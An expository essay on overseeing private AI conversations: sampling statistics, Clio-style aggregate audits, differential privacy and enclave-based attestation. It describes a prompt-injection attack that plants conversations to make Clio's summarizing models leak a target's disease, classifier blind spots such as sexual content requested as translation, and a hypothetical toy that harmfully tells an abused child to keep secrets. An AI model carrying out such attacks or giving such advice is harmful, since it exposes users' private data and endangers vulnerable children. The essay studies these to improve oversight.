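Suppose a company checks a random sample of sessions and finds no failures. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) deals with the same situation in medicine. Surgeons were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. Eypasch and his colleagues pointed out that a complication may still happen, and recommended a simple rule. If more than 30 operations have passed without the event, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n, where n is the number of operations.

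If each session fails independently with probability p, the chance that n sessions in a row have no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. That chance is 5% when np = ln 20, or almost exactly 3, which gives the rule p = 3/n. If the failure rate were any higher, the sample would contain at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

In 2026 Anthropic let three outside research groups study how people use its Claude models, each with a sample of roughly 250,000 conversations (*Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, 2026). Those studies were about how people work and feel, but the sample size is realistic for a safety audit. If a company checked 250,000 random sessions and found no failures, the upper limit on its failure rate would be 3/250,000, or 1.2 in 100,000. At 100 million sessions a day, that limit still allows 1,200 failures every day. The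 true number could be zero, but the company couldn't tell from this sample. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, it would have to check 300 million sessions, or three full days of traffic, without finding a failure.

This assumes that the checker recognizes every failure. If it catches only a share s, the sample will show failures at a rate of ps rather than p, and the limit becomes 3/(ns). A checker that catches half the failures raises the limit from 1,200 a day to 2,400, and one that catches a tenth raises it to 12,000. Vets face the same problem. *A descriptive study of the prevalence of atypical and classical scrapie* considers a country that had tested 4,092 sheep for a brain disease, and assumes that the disease affected 0.65 animals in every thousand. The chance of finding no cases was 7% with perfect testing and 26% if the testing caught only half the cases.

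A company using an automated checker usually doesn't know s, the share of failures the checker catches. To measure it, someone has to collect sessions with known failures and count how many the checker finds, which normally requires people to read sessions. If they read invented or donated sessions instead, they measure s only for those sessions. Anthropic had a similar problem when its outside researchers wrote questions for Claude to answer about each conversation and saw only the resulting categories and percentages. Anthropic found errors hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. The researchers had tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations.

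False alarms are a different problem. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches ...* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) explains how countries show that their cattle are free of a disease. The calculations usually assume no false positives, because when a disease is absent or rare, vets investigate every positive test until they confirm it or rule it out. For an AI used in a bedroom, that investigation would mean opening the session. A company that forbids this can report how many sessions its checker flagged, but it may never be able to say that all of them were false alarms.

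### Volunteers and test users

The 3/n rule also requires the sessions to be random and independent. Studying volunteers who donate their conversations, or testers paid by the company, respects privacy because they have agreed to it. But their sessions don't meet this requirement, and collecting more of them doesn't fix the problem.

A bigger sample reduces the error that comes from chance, but not the error that comes from differences between people who answer and people who don't, so an estimate can become more precise and still be wrong. The best-known demonstration is a survey run through Facebook during the COVID-19 pandemic, which collected about 250,000 responses a week from American adults. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) showed that the survey overestimated vaccination, and that a survey of this size can be no more accurate than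 a random sample of 10 people.

With private AI systems, that difference is probably large and related to the harm. A parent who is mistreating a child is unlikely to let a company listen to the child's toy. Volunteers may also hold back because they know they are being monitored. Paid testers use the product the way its maker expects. Singh, Vecchione and colleagues (2025), in *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices*, found that people regularly use chatbots as mental health tools, whatever the developers call them. A developer that tests a "companion" with cheerful adults who want company will learn little about how it responds to someone in despair.

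Even a random sample of real traffic can leave out the users an overseer is concerned about. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the three studies included no conversations from customers who build products on Claude through its programming interface. If a toy maker used Claude this way, the studies left out the children who used its toys.

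Statisticians can sometimes predict rare failures from much smaller tests, but they need a similar assumption. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from evaluation queries to deployments with far more queries, but it doesn't account for changes in the kind of query. To address this, it suggests building the test set from past usage or a small trial release. In a child's room, someone would have to collect those conversations first.

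Sessions from the same person are not independent either. For *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), a study of privacy risks, 1,252 recruited volunteers donated 202,590 ChatGPT conversations, or about 162 each. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* gives a standard correction for animals from the same herd, and it works for conversations from the same person too. The effective sample is the actual sample divided by

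D = 1 + (b − 1)ρ

where b is the number of sessions per person and ρ measures how alike one person's sessions are, from 0 (no more alike than anyone else's) to 1 (identical). If ρ were only 0.05, D would be about 9, and the donated conversations would be worth about 22,000 independent ones. If failure depended entirely on who the user was, ρ would be 1 and each volunteer would count once. A clean result would then limit the failure rate to about 1 in 400 people, which is very weak evidence about a children's product.

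### Three toys

Three hypothetical talking toys each sometimes tell a child something dangerous. The bear fails at random, once in a million conversations. The rabbit fails in every session that lasts more than three hours. The owl fails only with one kind of vulnerable child.

Like the bear, real language models give answers that vary from one run to the next. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) gave a model the same prompts repeatedly under fixed settings. The model failed about 5.5% of the time even at a temperature of zero, which is supposed to remove randomness from its choice of words. The bear fails far less often, but if children have a million conversations a day with it, an average of one a day goes wrong. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates failures in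 deployment the same way, by multiplying the probability of failure by the number of queries.

An audit of 250,000 random conversations with the bear has a 78% chance of finding nothing. If it finds nothing, the company could truthfully report a failure rate below 1.2 in 100,000. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure, it would have to check three million conversations. Software verification doesn't help, because the bear runs the same software when it fails as when it doesn't. Case detection could find the bad conversation on the day it happened, but only if a monitor examined every conversation and recognized the failure.

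One confirmed case would be valuable evidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a test that uses 520 prompts to determine whether a model fails once in 10,000 times or half as often. A single harmful output provides about 26 times as much evidence as a clean result. But at a failure rate of 1%, the clean result is the stronger evidence. Companies are therefore right to cite clean tests for common faults, but should be much more careful about citing them for rare ones.

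**The rabbit** is easier to detect. If one session in 10,000 lasts more than three hours, a random sample of 250,000 sessions will contain about 25 of them, and all 25 will have gone wrong. Estimating the failure rate will therefore reveal the fault, provided the checker examines whole sessions. A single tester could also find it by running a session for more than three hours, but a million ten-minute tests would miss it. For the same reason, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone reading that a drug caused no harms to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

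The company can also prevent the rabbit's failures by ending each session after two hours, which doesn't require knowing anything a child says. Software verification then becomes useful, because it can show that the toy in the child's room has the timer.

**The owl** is the hardest case. Suppose one child in 50,000 is being hurt by someone at home and asks the owl whether to tell, and the owl always advises keeping it secret. A random sample of 250,000 conversations, each with a different child, would include about five such children. That should be enough to reveal the problem, but there are several ways to miss it.

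The checker may miss the failure. "Keep it a secret" is good advice about a birthday present, and only the rest of the conversation shows that it is terrible advice here. For this failure, s could be close to zero even if the checker does well on swearing or instructions for starting fires. The failure may also disappear from the results. To protect users, Anthropic's tool drops any group of conversations below a minimum size, and Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially. Five children could easily fall below the minimum. In this case, privacy and oversight conflict directly, because the rule that prevents a reader from identifying five abused children also hides the owl's failure.

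The owl's fault is also hard to see in an average, because the overall failure rate is only 2 in 100,000 even though the rate for these children is 100%. If the owl had answered all five children well, the company could conclude, by the same 95% standard, only that it fails such children at most 45% of the time. To bring that limit down to 1 in 1,000, the company would need about 3,000 conversations without a failure, all with children in this situation. Meletis and colleagues describe how vets test the animals most likely to carry a disease. A toy company could do the same only if somebody, or some software, first worked out which children were being hurt, which is far more intrusive than counting failures.

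Only case detection could help one of these children in time, and a parent may be the wrong person to alert. Redress is unlikely because the child doesn't know the owl has done anything wrong. Prevention could work if the designers thought of such a child beforehand and gave the owl a safe answer.

### Structured transparency

The guarantees so far specify what information must leave a private space, but not how to keep everything else inside or why the recipient should believe what they receive. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) offers a framework for both. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces standards, set in advance, about who can know what, when they can know it and what they can do with it. One of the paper's examples is a bomb-sniffing dog, which can show that a suitcase is safe without anyone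 seeing the clothes inside.

They divide the task into five parts and illustrate each with a letter. The last column applies the five parts to a toy company that wants to publish how often its toy fails.

| Part | In a letter | In a count of a toy's failures |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | The envelope stops the postal service from reading it | Software checks the sessions and no person opens them |
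| Output privacy | The writer leaves out sensitive details | Nobody can work out from the count which child was involved |
| Input verification | The signature shows who wrote it | A regulator can confirm that the sessions are real and that the company didn't leave out bad ones |
| Output verification | The wax seal shows that nobody has tampered with it | The regulator can confirm that the agreed checker ran and produced the published number |
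| Flow governance | The letter travels in a safe that only the recipient can open | The company cannot change the question, the checker or the recipient on its own |

Each part has its own tools. The main one for output privacy is differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can change a published result.

Trask and colleagues also explain why ordinary methods make this difficult. Once someone has a copy of information, its owner can do little to control how they use it. It is also hard to share one piece of information without revealing others. A driver who wants to prove her age has to show her address too, and a hospital that wants to prove from video that a patient fell may have to show him undressed. An independent overseer can help, but then someone has to watch the overseer, who now has the sensitive information, as with the contractors who read ChatGPT conversations.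 Trask and colleagues argue that newer cryptographic tools can reduce both the extra disclosure and the need to watch the overseer by letting an auditor run specific tests on data without seeing it.

The framework's most useful addition is its attention to verification, which discussions of privacy tend to neglect. A company could protect every child's privacy and report no failures in 250,000 sessions, but have chosen the sessions least likely to contain any. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023), which applies the framework to AI, warns that privacy for inputs and outputs can conflict with the recipient's need to check that information is accurate. Redress involves the same conflict, because a parent who releases ten minutes of a recording will have to show that it is genuine, preferably without releasing the other ten hours.

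Organizations have begun to put the framework into practice. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* presents software that lets organizations work together on data they do not share. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announces joint research on testing AI systems when the data, the model or the test questions must stay confidential. Both projects involve evaluating models, which is easier than overseeing a toy while a child plays with it.

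Structured transparency leaves the owl's problem mostly unsolved. Output verification can prove that the agreed checker examined the right conversations and that the company reported the result honestly, but not that the checker would recognize dangerous advice about secrets, so s remains unknown. Trask and colleagues also acknowledge that a precisely controlled flow of information may still be a bad one, so they say one must always ask of an ideal flow, "ideal for whom?" A company could, for example, analyze people's private lives in perfectly encrypted form and use the results to manipulate them.

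## Auditing many conversations without reading any

In an aggregate audit, a model reads the conversations and people see only totals and descriptions of groups. Anthropic's version is the best documented. The company introduced it as Clio in December 2024 and renamed it Anthropic Insights in August 2026, according to a note on Anthropic's *Clio* (2024). Outside researchers have used it, audited it and attacked a copy of it, so there is more evidence about this substitute for human review than about most others.

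### How Clio works

Suppose a father asks Claude how to get his two-year-old to sleep. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe what happens if his conversation is in the sample:

1. A model reads the conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted. It has instructions to leave out names and other identifying details, so its answer might be "get advice on a toddler's sleep".
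2. A second model turns each answer into a list of numbers, in such a way that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm called k-means then gathers similar answers into groups.
3. Clio discards any group that has too few conversations or too few different accounts.
4. Another model reads a sample of each remaining group and writes a title and a short summary, again with instructions to omit anything private.
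5. A last model audits the summaries, and Clio deletes those that it rates as revealing private information.

The analyst sees the surviving groups on a map, sorted under broader headings. She can color them by another attribute, such as how often Claude refused a request, but she never sees what the father wrote. A run over 100,000 conversations cost about $49 in 2024, so even a small toy company could afford a daily run.

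Tamkin and colleagues define private information as anything that could identify a person, a small group such as a village of 100 people, or a particular organization. They offer no mathematical proof that the summaries meet this standard, because they found formal guarantees hard to apply to free text. Instead, they relied on each layer to catch what the others missed, and tested the result.

In an accuracy test on 19,476 synthetic chats with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A privacy audit of a run over 5,000 real conversations found no group summary that contained private information.

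Those were good results for 2024, but the accuracy figure only measures how well Clio recognized the topic of a conversation. Anthropic has since warned that the original tests did not cover questions that ask Claude to judge a model's behavior or a user's emotional state. Anyone overseeing a therapy chatbot would mainly want to ask those kinds of questions.

### Safety runs

Anthropic also uses Clio to catch people who misuse Claude. In these safety runs, it turns off the minimum group sizes and the audit of the summaries, and a small number of authorized staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Anthropic tells users about these runs in a help page, *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, where it also promises that research runs give employees no access to raw conversations.

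In one safety run, Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Staff with permission to read flagged conversations had to investigate before they concluded that somebody was running the accounts together and removed them. The best evidence that Clio catches wrongdoing therefore comes from safety runs, which lack its main privacy protections. A company that promised its users it would do only research runs could not expect the same results.

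Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to look for mistakes in Anthropic's safety classifiers. They compared how often the classifiers flagged conversations in each group with how worrying a Claude model rated them. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they disagreed, the group descriptions often showed why. The classifiers flagged résumés and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and often missed sexual content when a user asked for it as a translation. A company could find these mistakes from the group descriptions, without reading any conversations.

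Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio cannot prove a behavior is absent and is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse.

### The 2026 pilot

In 2026, three outside groups each studied about 250,000 Claude conversations, using questions they chose themselves. The Stanford and Oxford groups used conversations from Claude.ai, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used conversations from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The Stanford group found that in more than half of its conversations, people handed Claude consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such work for themselves. The group produced this finding without anyone outside Anthropic seeing a conversation.

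Anthropic kept the right to review the researchers' work for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and anything that might help people break its rules. Its staff read every group description before passing it on. In each study they altered or removed about 2% to 3% of the groups, because those descriptions explained how users had got around Claude's safeguards.

Anthropic also gave the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to try to identify anyone from the descriptions. The lab identified no users, but it linked one group to a popular open-source project because the description repeated phrases peculiar to that software. Anthropic did not count this as a breach of privacy, since the project has many unrelated users, but it plans to raise its minimum group sizes as a result.

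Anthropic (2026) admits that accuracy was harder to check than privacy, because nobody could open the conversations behind a doubtful category. The company withheld the results of one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had produced misleading descriptions.

Anthropic's guidance to the researchers warns that a model asked what Claude did wrong in each conversation will find something wrong in every one, however small. The summaries can then exaggerate the fault, describing agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". Two runs over the same conversations will also produce different groups. Anthropic therefore advises researchers not to use the groups to measure how common a harm is. It recommends measuring that with questions that have a fixed set of answers, including one for nothing to report.

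Even with fixed answers, the counts can be very small. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports using the tool on 250,000 conversations and finding requests that broke the company's election rules in about 0.002% of them, or about five conversations. Even if the model judged all 250,000 correctly, the true rate could by chance be anywhere from a third of that figure to more than twice it.

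### Accidental and deliberate leaks

Group descriptions can expose people even when nobody attacks the system. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted traceable strings, such as invented email addresses, in 3,000 synthetic conversations and looked for them in the summaries. When the software summarized a group by quoting examples, strings leaked from 50 of the 52 groups that contained any. Mehta then discarded groups of fewer than 25 conversations and deleted anything that looked like an address, a phone number or a planted string. This stopped the leaks but removed 41% of the groups. The test was fairly easy for the defense, which was designed to match the planted strings, and the test would have missed a secret that the summary paraphrased.

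*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a deliberate attack on a local copy of Clio rather than Anthropic's own system. The data combined synthetic medical conversations with 1,000 real chats from WildChat. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn their disease.

The attacker had only the access of an ordinary user who could also read the published summaries. He submitted conversations similar enough to the target's for Clio to group them together, and included instructions meant to make Clio's models reveal what the target had said. A minimum group size protects a user by hiding their conversations among other people's, but this fails if the attacker wrote all the other conversations in the group.

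With models from the Qwen family, the attacker named a disease for 65% of the targets and was nearly always right. With Claude models, for which Anthropic had written Clio's prompts, the attacker named one for 17% and was right every time. An educated guess from the target's age, gender and symptom was right in 22% of cases, but someone guessing would not know which guesses were right. The attack worked less often on larger samples. When the copy used Claude models to process 100,000 chats, the attack worked on 2% of the targets, even though the attacker now knew five symptoms.

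Across four families of models, 163 summaries revealed a target's disease, and Clio's final safeguard, an auditing model, flagged none of them. It gave more than half of them the top privacy score, partly because they contained no names or locations. But a summary that mentions a 52-year-old woman with a rare disease might still let her neighbors recognize her.

When Annamalai and colleagues reported the weakness, Anthropic acknowledged the general risk, commented on how feasible the attack was, and listed defenses it was exploring, including better filtering and tighter access to the tool. In its August document on the pilot, Anthropic says that planting conversations is possible but would take effort far out of proportion to the reward. Anthropic announces the period a study covers only afterwards, so an attacker would have to plant conversations without knowing which period would count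 or what the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would then have to be selected in random sampling and get past human reviewers.

Annamalai and colleagues reply that the Imperial audit did not rule out their attack, because it assumed an attacker who knows only what Anthropic publishes. An outside researcher, or someone who knows one, could learn a study's design in advance. They also doubt that the number of conversations required would stop anyone, since malicious users reportedly already insert conversations on a huge scale. They think a privacy audit is most informative when it assumes a stronger attacker than currently seems practical.

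They are right about the audit, but random sampling protects Claude's users better than their reply allows. If Anthropic samples 250,000 conversations from 100 million, each conversation has a 1 in 400 chance of being chosen. An attacker can't raise that chance for his victim's conversation, however many conversations he plants, so an attempt to learn one person's secret would nearly always fail. But a small company, such as the maker of a therapy app with 1,000 conversations a day, might audit them all. The victim's conversation would then be certain to be included, and the experiment with 1,000 chats is uncomfortably close to that situation.

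In *Research highlight*, privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines concedes that Clio may not need a formal guarantee in practice. One of his reasons, that Anthropic did not share the data publicly, is weaker now that it has published the pilot's group descriptions. He mainly argues that any system its maker calls "privacy-preserving" should meet the standard of proof expected of a new cryptographic protocol, which nobody takes seriously until its designers state which attackers it can withstand and show why.

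### Differential privacy

Differential privacy meets that demand by limiting how much a published result can depend on any one person. Let M be a procedure that takes a set of records, adds some randomness and publishes a result. Two sets of records are neighbors if they differ only in one person's data. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbors x and x′ and every set E of possible results,

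Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ.

The smaller the number ε (epsilon), the stronger the protection. With ε = 0.1, nothing that one child says can make any result more than about 1.1 times as likely. With ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, and with ε = 5 it is 148. The second number, δ, is a small extra allowance on top of this limit. Specialists call the guarantee pure when δ is zero.

Counts are easy to protect this way. Suppose an audit finds that a toy gave dangerous advice to 40 children. Before publishing the number, the company adds random noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1/ε. If ε is 1, the noise will be between −3 and 3 about 95% of the time, so the company will probably publish a number between 37 and 43. In a sample of 250,000 children, that error hardly matters. The company can therefore protect privacy and still estimate the rate of harm, unless the harm is extremely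 rare.

Repeated questions use up the protection because their epsilons add up, so ten separate counts with ε = 1 have a total ε of 10. *Synopsis* (Xiao, Gorelick and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets journalists count donated WhatsApp messages on a topic without being able to read any. Journalists can also ask only whether the count has passed a threshold, and the more accurate version of that question uses up protection only when the answer is yes. A regulator could use that version to check every week whether the number of dangerous replies from a toy had passed a threshold, and would use up little protection while the answer stayed no.

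Written descriptions are much harder to protect than counts. In *URANIA*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe a system they built at Google that protects such descriptions. Urania groups conversations with a differentially private form of clustering and adds noise to the size of each group before deciding whether to keep it. A model chooses up to five keywords from a set list for each conversation in a sample, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts too. Another model then describes each group using only its most frequent keywords. This second model never sees a conversation, so an instruction hidden in one conversation cannot make it repeat another. Knop and Liu (2025) point out in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* that the privacy guarantee does not depend on how well a model removes private details.

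Urania loses a lot of detail in exchange for formal privacy protection. Liu and colleagues compared its output with that of a simplified Clio that lacked this protection. Urania covered 72% of the topics the simplified Clio found at the loosest privacy setting, and only 8% at the strictest. The number of groups fell from about 3,700 to about 300. With the noise switched off, coverage was 91%, so the noise caused most of the loss. Liu and colleagues could not tell which topics had disappeared, but they suspect that the clustering systematically excludes certain kinds of conversation. Those could include unusual harms that an overseer would want to find.

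The surviving descriptions were no worse than the other system's. A model asked to pick the better of two summaries chose Urania's between 62% and 70% of the time. But when it scored each one separately on a scale of 1 to 5, both systems' summaries averaged below 1.4.

Even Urania's strictest setting had a total ε of about 4 or 5. In the worst case, one conversation could make a result about 55 to 148 times as likely. Urania also protects single conversations rather than people, so its guarantee is far weaker for a teenager who confides in a chatbot every night for a year and contributes 365 conversations.

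But attackers often achieve much less than the worst case. Annamalai and colleagues tried their attack on Urania with ε = 25, where the factor e^ε is about 72 billion and the formal guarantee is almost meaningless. Every disease the attacker named was correct against their copy of Clio, compared with between 15% and 51% against Urania, depending on the models, because the noise sometimes put an unrelated disease into a description. At ε = 50, the attacker was again right every time against one of the four model families.

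A weak attack can make a system look safer than it is. Google's test measured how well an attacker could tell whether a particular conversation was in the data, on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means certainty. The attacker scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the unprotected system. Someone who saw only that test might conclude that a system like Clio was nearly safe without formal protection.

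### Why a private audit cannot find one harmed child

The inequality that defines differential privacy also limits what an overseer can find out. Suppose she wants to use an audit's published results to tell whether a toy harmed one particular girl. Before reading the results, the overseer decides to raise an alarm if they fall in some set E. Let x be the data if the toy did not harm the girl and x′ the data if it did, with every other child's data the same.

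Her false-alarm probability is a = Pr[M(x) ∈ E]. The power of her test, which is its chance of raising the alarm when the toy did harm the girl, is Pr[M(x′) ∈ E]. Because x and x′ differ only in one child's data, pure differential privacy immediately gives

power ≤ e^ε · a.

Wasserman and Zhou proved this in *A statistical framework for differential privacy* (2008). If ε is 1 and the overseer accepts a 1% probability of a false alarm, the power is at most 2.7%. The limit holds for every E, so a better rule or a better model for interpreting the results can't raise the power above it.

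If she applies such a rule to each of 50,000 children, one of whom the toy has harmed, she should expect about 500 false alarms and has less than a 3% chance of flagging the harmed child. As *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) observes, the power approaches the false-alarm probability as ε approaches zero, where the rule would do no better than picking children at random.

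A larger ε would relax the limit. With ε = 5, e^ε · a exceeds 1, so the limit no longer rules anything out. But a stranger could then use the same results to test for the girl's secrets just as accurately. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) defines privacy by this trade-off between false alarms and missed cases. Anyone who can tell from the published results that this girl came to harm has learned something private about her, even if they mean to help. Case detection therefore has to happen outside the audit, for example through a monitor that examines her session and alerts someone directly.

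Groups are different. To get from data in which k children are safe to data in which the toy has harmed all k, change one child's data at a time. Each change multiplies the probability of an alarm by at most e^ε, so after k changes

power ≤ e^(kε) · a.

*Formal Privacy Guarantees with Invariant Statistics* (2024) likewise notes that protection diminishes as a group grows. With ε = 1 and a = 0.01, it diminishes fast:

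| Number of harmed children | Highest power the bound allows |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 4 | 55% |
| 5 | No limit, since the formula gives 148% |

A sample of 250,000 conversations with the owl would also include about five abused children. So differential privacy with ε = 1 allows an audit to detect the owl's fault, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

Suppose the company knows to count the children who got this advice from the owl, and its checker makes no mistakes. It adds Laplace noise to the count and raises an alarm if the result is above 3.9, which happens 1% of the time when the true number is zero. With five harmed children, the alarm goes off 83% of the time. Now suppose the checker also wrongly flags about 100 harmless conversations in each sample, give or take ten. Five more flags are well within that variation, so if the company raises the threshold to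 keep false alarms at 1%, its chance of detecting the harm drops to about 3%. Nearly all of that drop comes from the checker's mistakes rather than the privacy noise.

More data would help, and a private test needs more of it. *The Test of Tests* (2023) offers a general way to make a statistical test private. For a test that detects an effect 80% of the time with a 5% false-alarm rate, it calculates that the private version with ε = 1 needs at most five times as much data. A company with millions of conversations has enough for that. The company would still have to think to ask about secrets, because a tool that finds topics by itself would probably drop such a small group.

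### Checking an auditor when nobody may read the evidence

If the checker's mistakes matter this much, the company has to measure them. With p for the true failure rate and s for the share of failures the checker catches, as before, let f be the share of harmless conversations that it flags by mistake. The audit will report a rate of

r = ps + (1 − p)f,

and solving for the true rate gives p = (r − f)/(s − f). Without s and f, the reported rate could be far too high or far too low.

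Anthropic's election figure of 0.002% shows how sensitive a small rate is to f. If the model wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 100,000, about half of the conversations it flagged would be false alarms. If it wrongly flagged two, there might have been no violations at all. By the 3/n rule, showing that f is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 conversations that somebody knows to be harmless, normally from reading them, and the checker must flag none of them.

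Auditors could test their questions on public chats, but the pilot showed that questions which work on WildChat can fail on Claude's real traffic. The gap would probably be wider for a toy, since few parents publish their children's conversations. A second model could also check the first without a person reading anything. Tamkin and colleagues did this when they compared Anthropic's classifiers with Claude's ratings, which they treated as correct. This comparison reveals only the mistakes that one model makes and the other doesn't. If both models rate "keep it a secret" as safe advice to an abused child, the comparison will miss the error.

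A better method is to adapt Mehta's planted strings. Testers could play a child in danger, hold a few hundred conversations with the toy, and add the ones that went badly to the data before the audit. The company knows how many it planted, so it can see what share the checker catches and remove the planted conversations from the published count. This estimates s without using any real child's conversation. The estimate depends on the acting, though, and an adult pretending to be a frightened six-year-old may give the checker clearer signals than a real child would.

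When the checker flags a conversation, the product could also ask the user whether a reviewer may read it. Reviewing the conversations of users who agree would help the company measure false alarms, though those users may not be representative. This seems reasonable for adults, but it fails for the owl because a parent would have to give permission.

Sometimes a person could check an audit's result by reading only a few conversations. If the election audit flagged five conversations, someone could read them in a few minutes and learn whether the violations were real, but the rules for research runs forbid it. Reading them would correct the published figure, though it wouldn't reveal violations the model had missed, and five people would lose privacy. A provider that allows this should tell users beforehand and limit the number of conversations opened, since the same argument could be made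 for every flagged conversation in every audit.

None of these methods lets outside researchers verify that the company running the analysis did it honestly. In the pilot, Anthropic drew the samples, ran the tool and edited the results on its own computers. There is no sign that it acted dishonestly, but the three research groups could not have noticed if a sample had left out the worst conversations. To rule that out, they would need evidence of which software ran and on which data. Engineers try to provide part of that evidence with trusted execution environments.

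## Proving what software runs without exposing the data

Users usually have to take a chatbot company's word when it promises to delete their conversations. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, can replace part of that trust with evidence. It is a hardware-isolated part of a computer that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or change. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2025) compares it to a lockbox that takes in data, runs a program and returns an answer, without anyone outside being able to see or alter the steps in between. In remote attestation, the hardware provides a signed statement that identifies the program in the box to an outsider.

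### One message to a therapy chatbot

Suppose a patient with bipolar disorder types into a therapy app that he has stopped taking his lithium. The app's model is too large for his phone, so it runs in an enclave in a data center.

1. When the enclave starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software it loads. The fingerprint, or hash, is a short string that comes out completely different if anyone changes a single character of the software. Engineers call this step measurement.
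2. The enclave creates a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it, and the private key never leaves the enclave.
3. The chip signs a statement containing the fingerprint and the public key. It signs with a secret key that nobody is supposed to be able to extract from the hardware.
4. The phone checks the signature and looks for the fingerprint on a list of approved versions. If either check fails, the phone sends nothing.
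5. The phone encrypts the message so that only this enclave can decrypt it. The company's other computers pass it along without being able to read it.
6. Inside the enclave, the software decrypts the message, the model writes a reply, and the software encrypts the reply for the phone.

A small therapy company would not have to build all this itself, because Google Cloud offers software that lets an ordinary app make these checks before it sends a prompt.

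The patient still has to trust the chip's maker, and everyone who handled the server before it reached the data center, to keep others out of the enclave, because the model reads his message there in plain text. Researchers keep finding weaknesses in this kind of hardware, and Google Cloud recorded new ones affecting Intel's and AMD's versions in February and April 2026. He also has to trust the app, which the therapy company probably wrote. If the app skipped the fourth step, it would look the same to him.

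Finally, someone has to read the code that the fingerprint identifies, because all the checks would still succeed if the approved program saved a copy of every conversation for marketing.

### Running a safety test in an enclave

A provider may not want to give an auditor its model, and the auditor may not want to give the provider its test questions, because the provider could train the model to pass. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses an enclave to avoid both disclosures. The provider encrypts the model and the auditor encrypts the questions so that only the enclave can decrypt them.

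| Item | Who supplies it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider | Its fingerprint |
| Test program and questions | The auditor, after agreeing on them with a regulator | Their fingerprints |
| Software that runs the enclave | Whoever builds the system, as open source | All of it |
| Score | The enclave, after running the test | The score, and a signed statement tying it to the fingerprints |

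The enclave publishes the signed statement in a public log. When someone wants to use the model, a second enclave loads it and compares its fingerprint with the one in the log. If they differ, the enclave stops. If they match, it attaches a signed statement to each reply that links the user's message, the reply, the model and its score.

This could help with redress. If the chatbot told the patient that stopping his lithium was a good idea, he could show a regulator that one exchange and prove the tested model had written the reply. He wouldn't have to release the rest of his conversations, and the company wouldn't have to keep any of them. He would have to keep the exchange himself, though, and realize something was wrong with it.

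Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud and ran three standard tests on a small Llama model, with 500 prompts each. The tests covered general knowledge, summarizing, and toxic output. In the enclave, the model answered 51.4% of the knowledge questions correctly and produced toxic text in 2.4% of the toxicity cases.

The prototype was slow and expensive. Processing 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) cost $5.80, about 48 times the 12 cents it cost to run the same model on an ordinary graphics processor. The difference arose mostly because the enclave could use only a general-purpose processor, though the enclave itself roughly doubled the cost. The prototype produced 1.84 tokens per second, so a 300-token reply would have taken nearly three minutes. Schnabl and colleagues expected that graphics processors with built-in enclave support could cut the overhead to about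 five times. Cloud companies now offer such processors, so cost is a weaker objection than it was in 2025.

A more lasting problem is that the model they tested was a compressed copy. The full model scored 58.9% on the knowledge questions, and the copy scored 51.4%. Their design lets a provider deploy the full model based on a test of the copy, with a signed statement that the copy was made from the full model. The statement proves where the copy came from, but not that the two models would treat a suicidal user the same way.

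Running a small test in an enclave that signs the result doesn't make the test more informative. By the 3/n rule, 500 prompts without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.6%.

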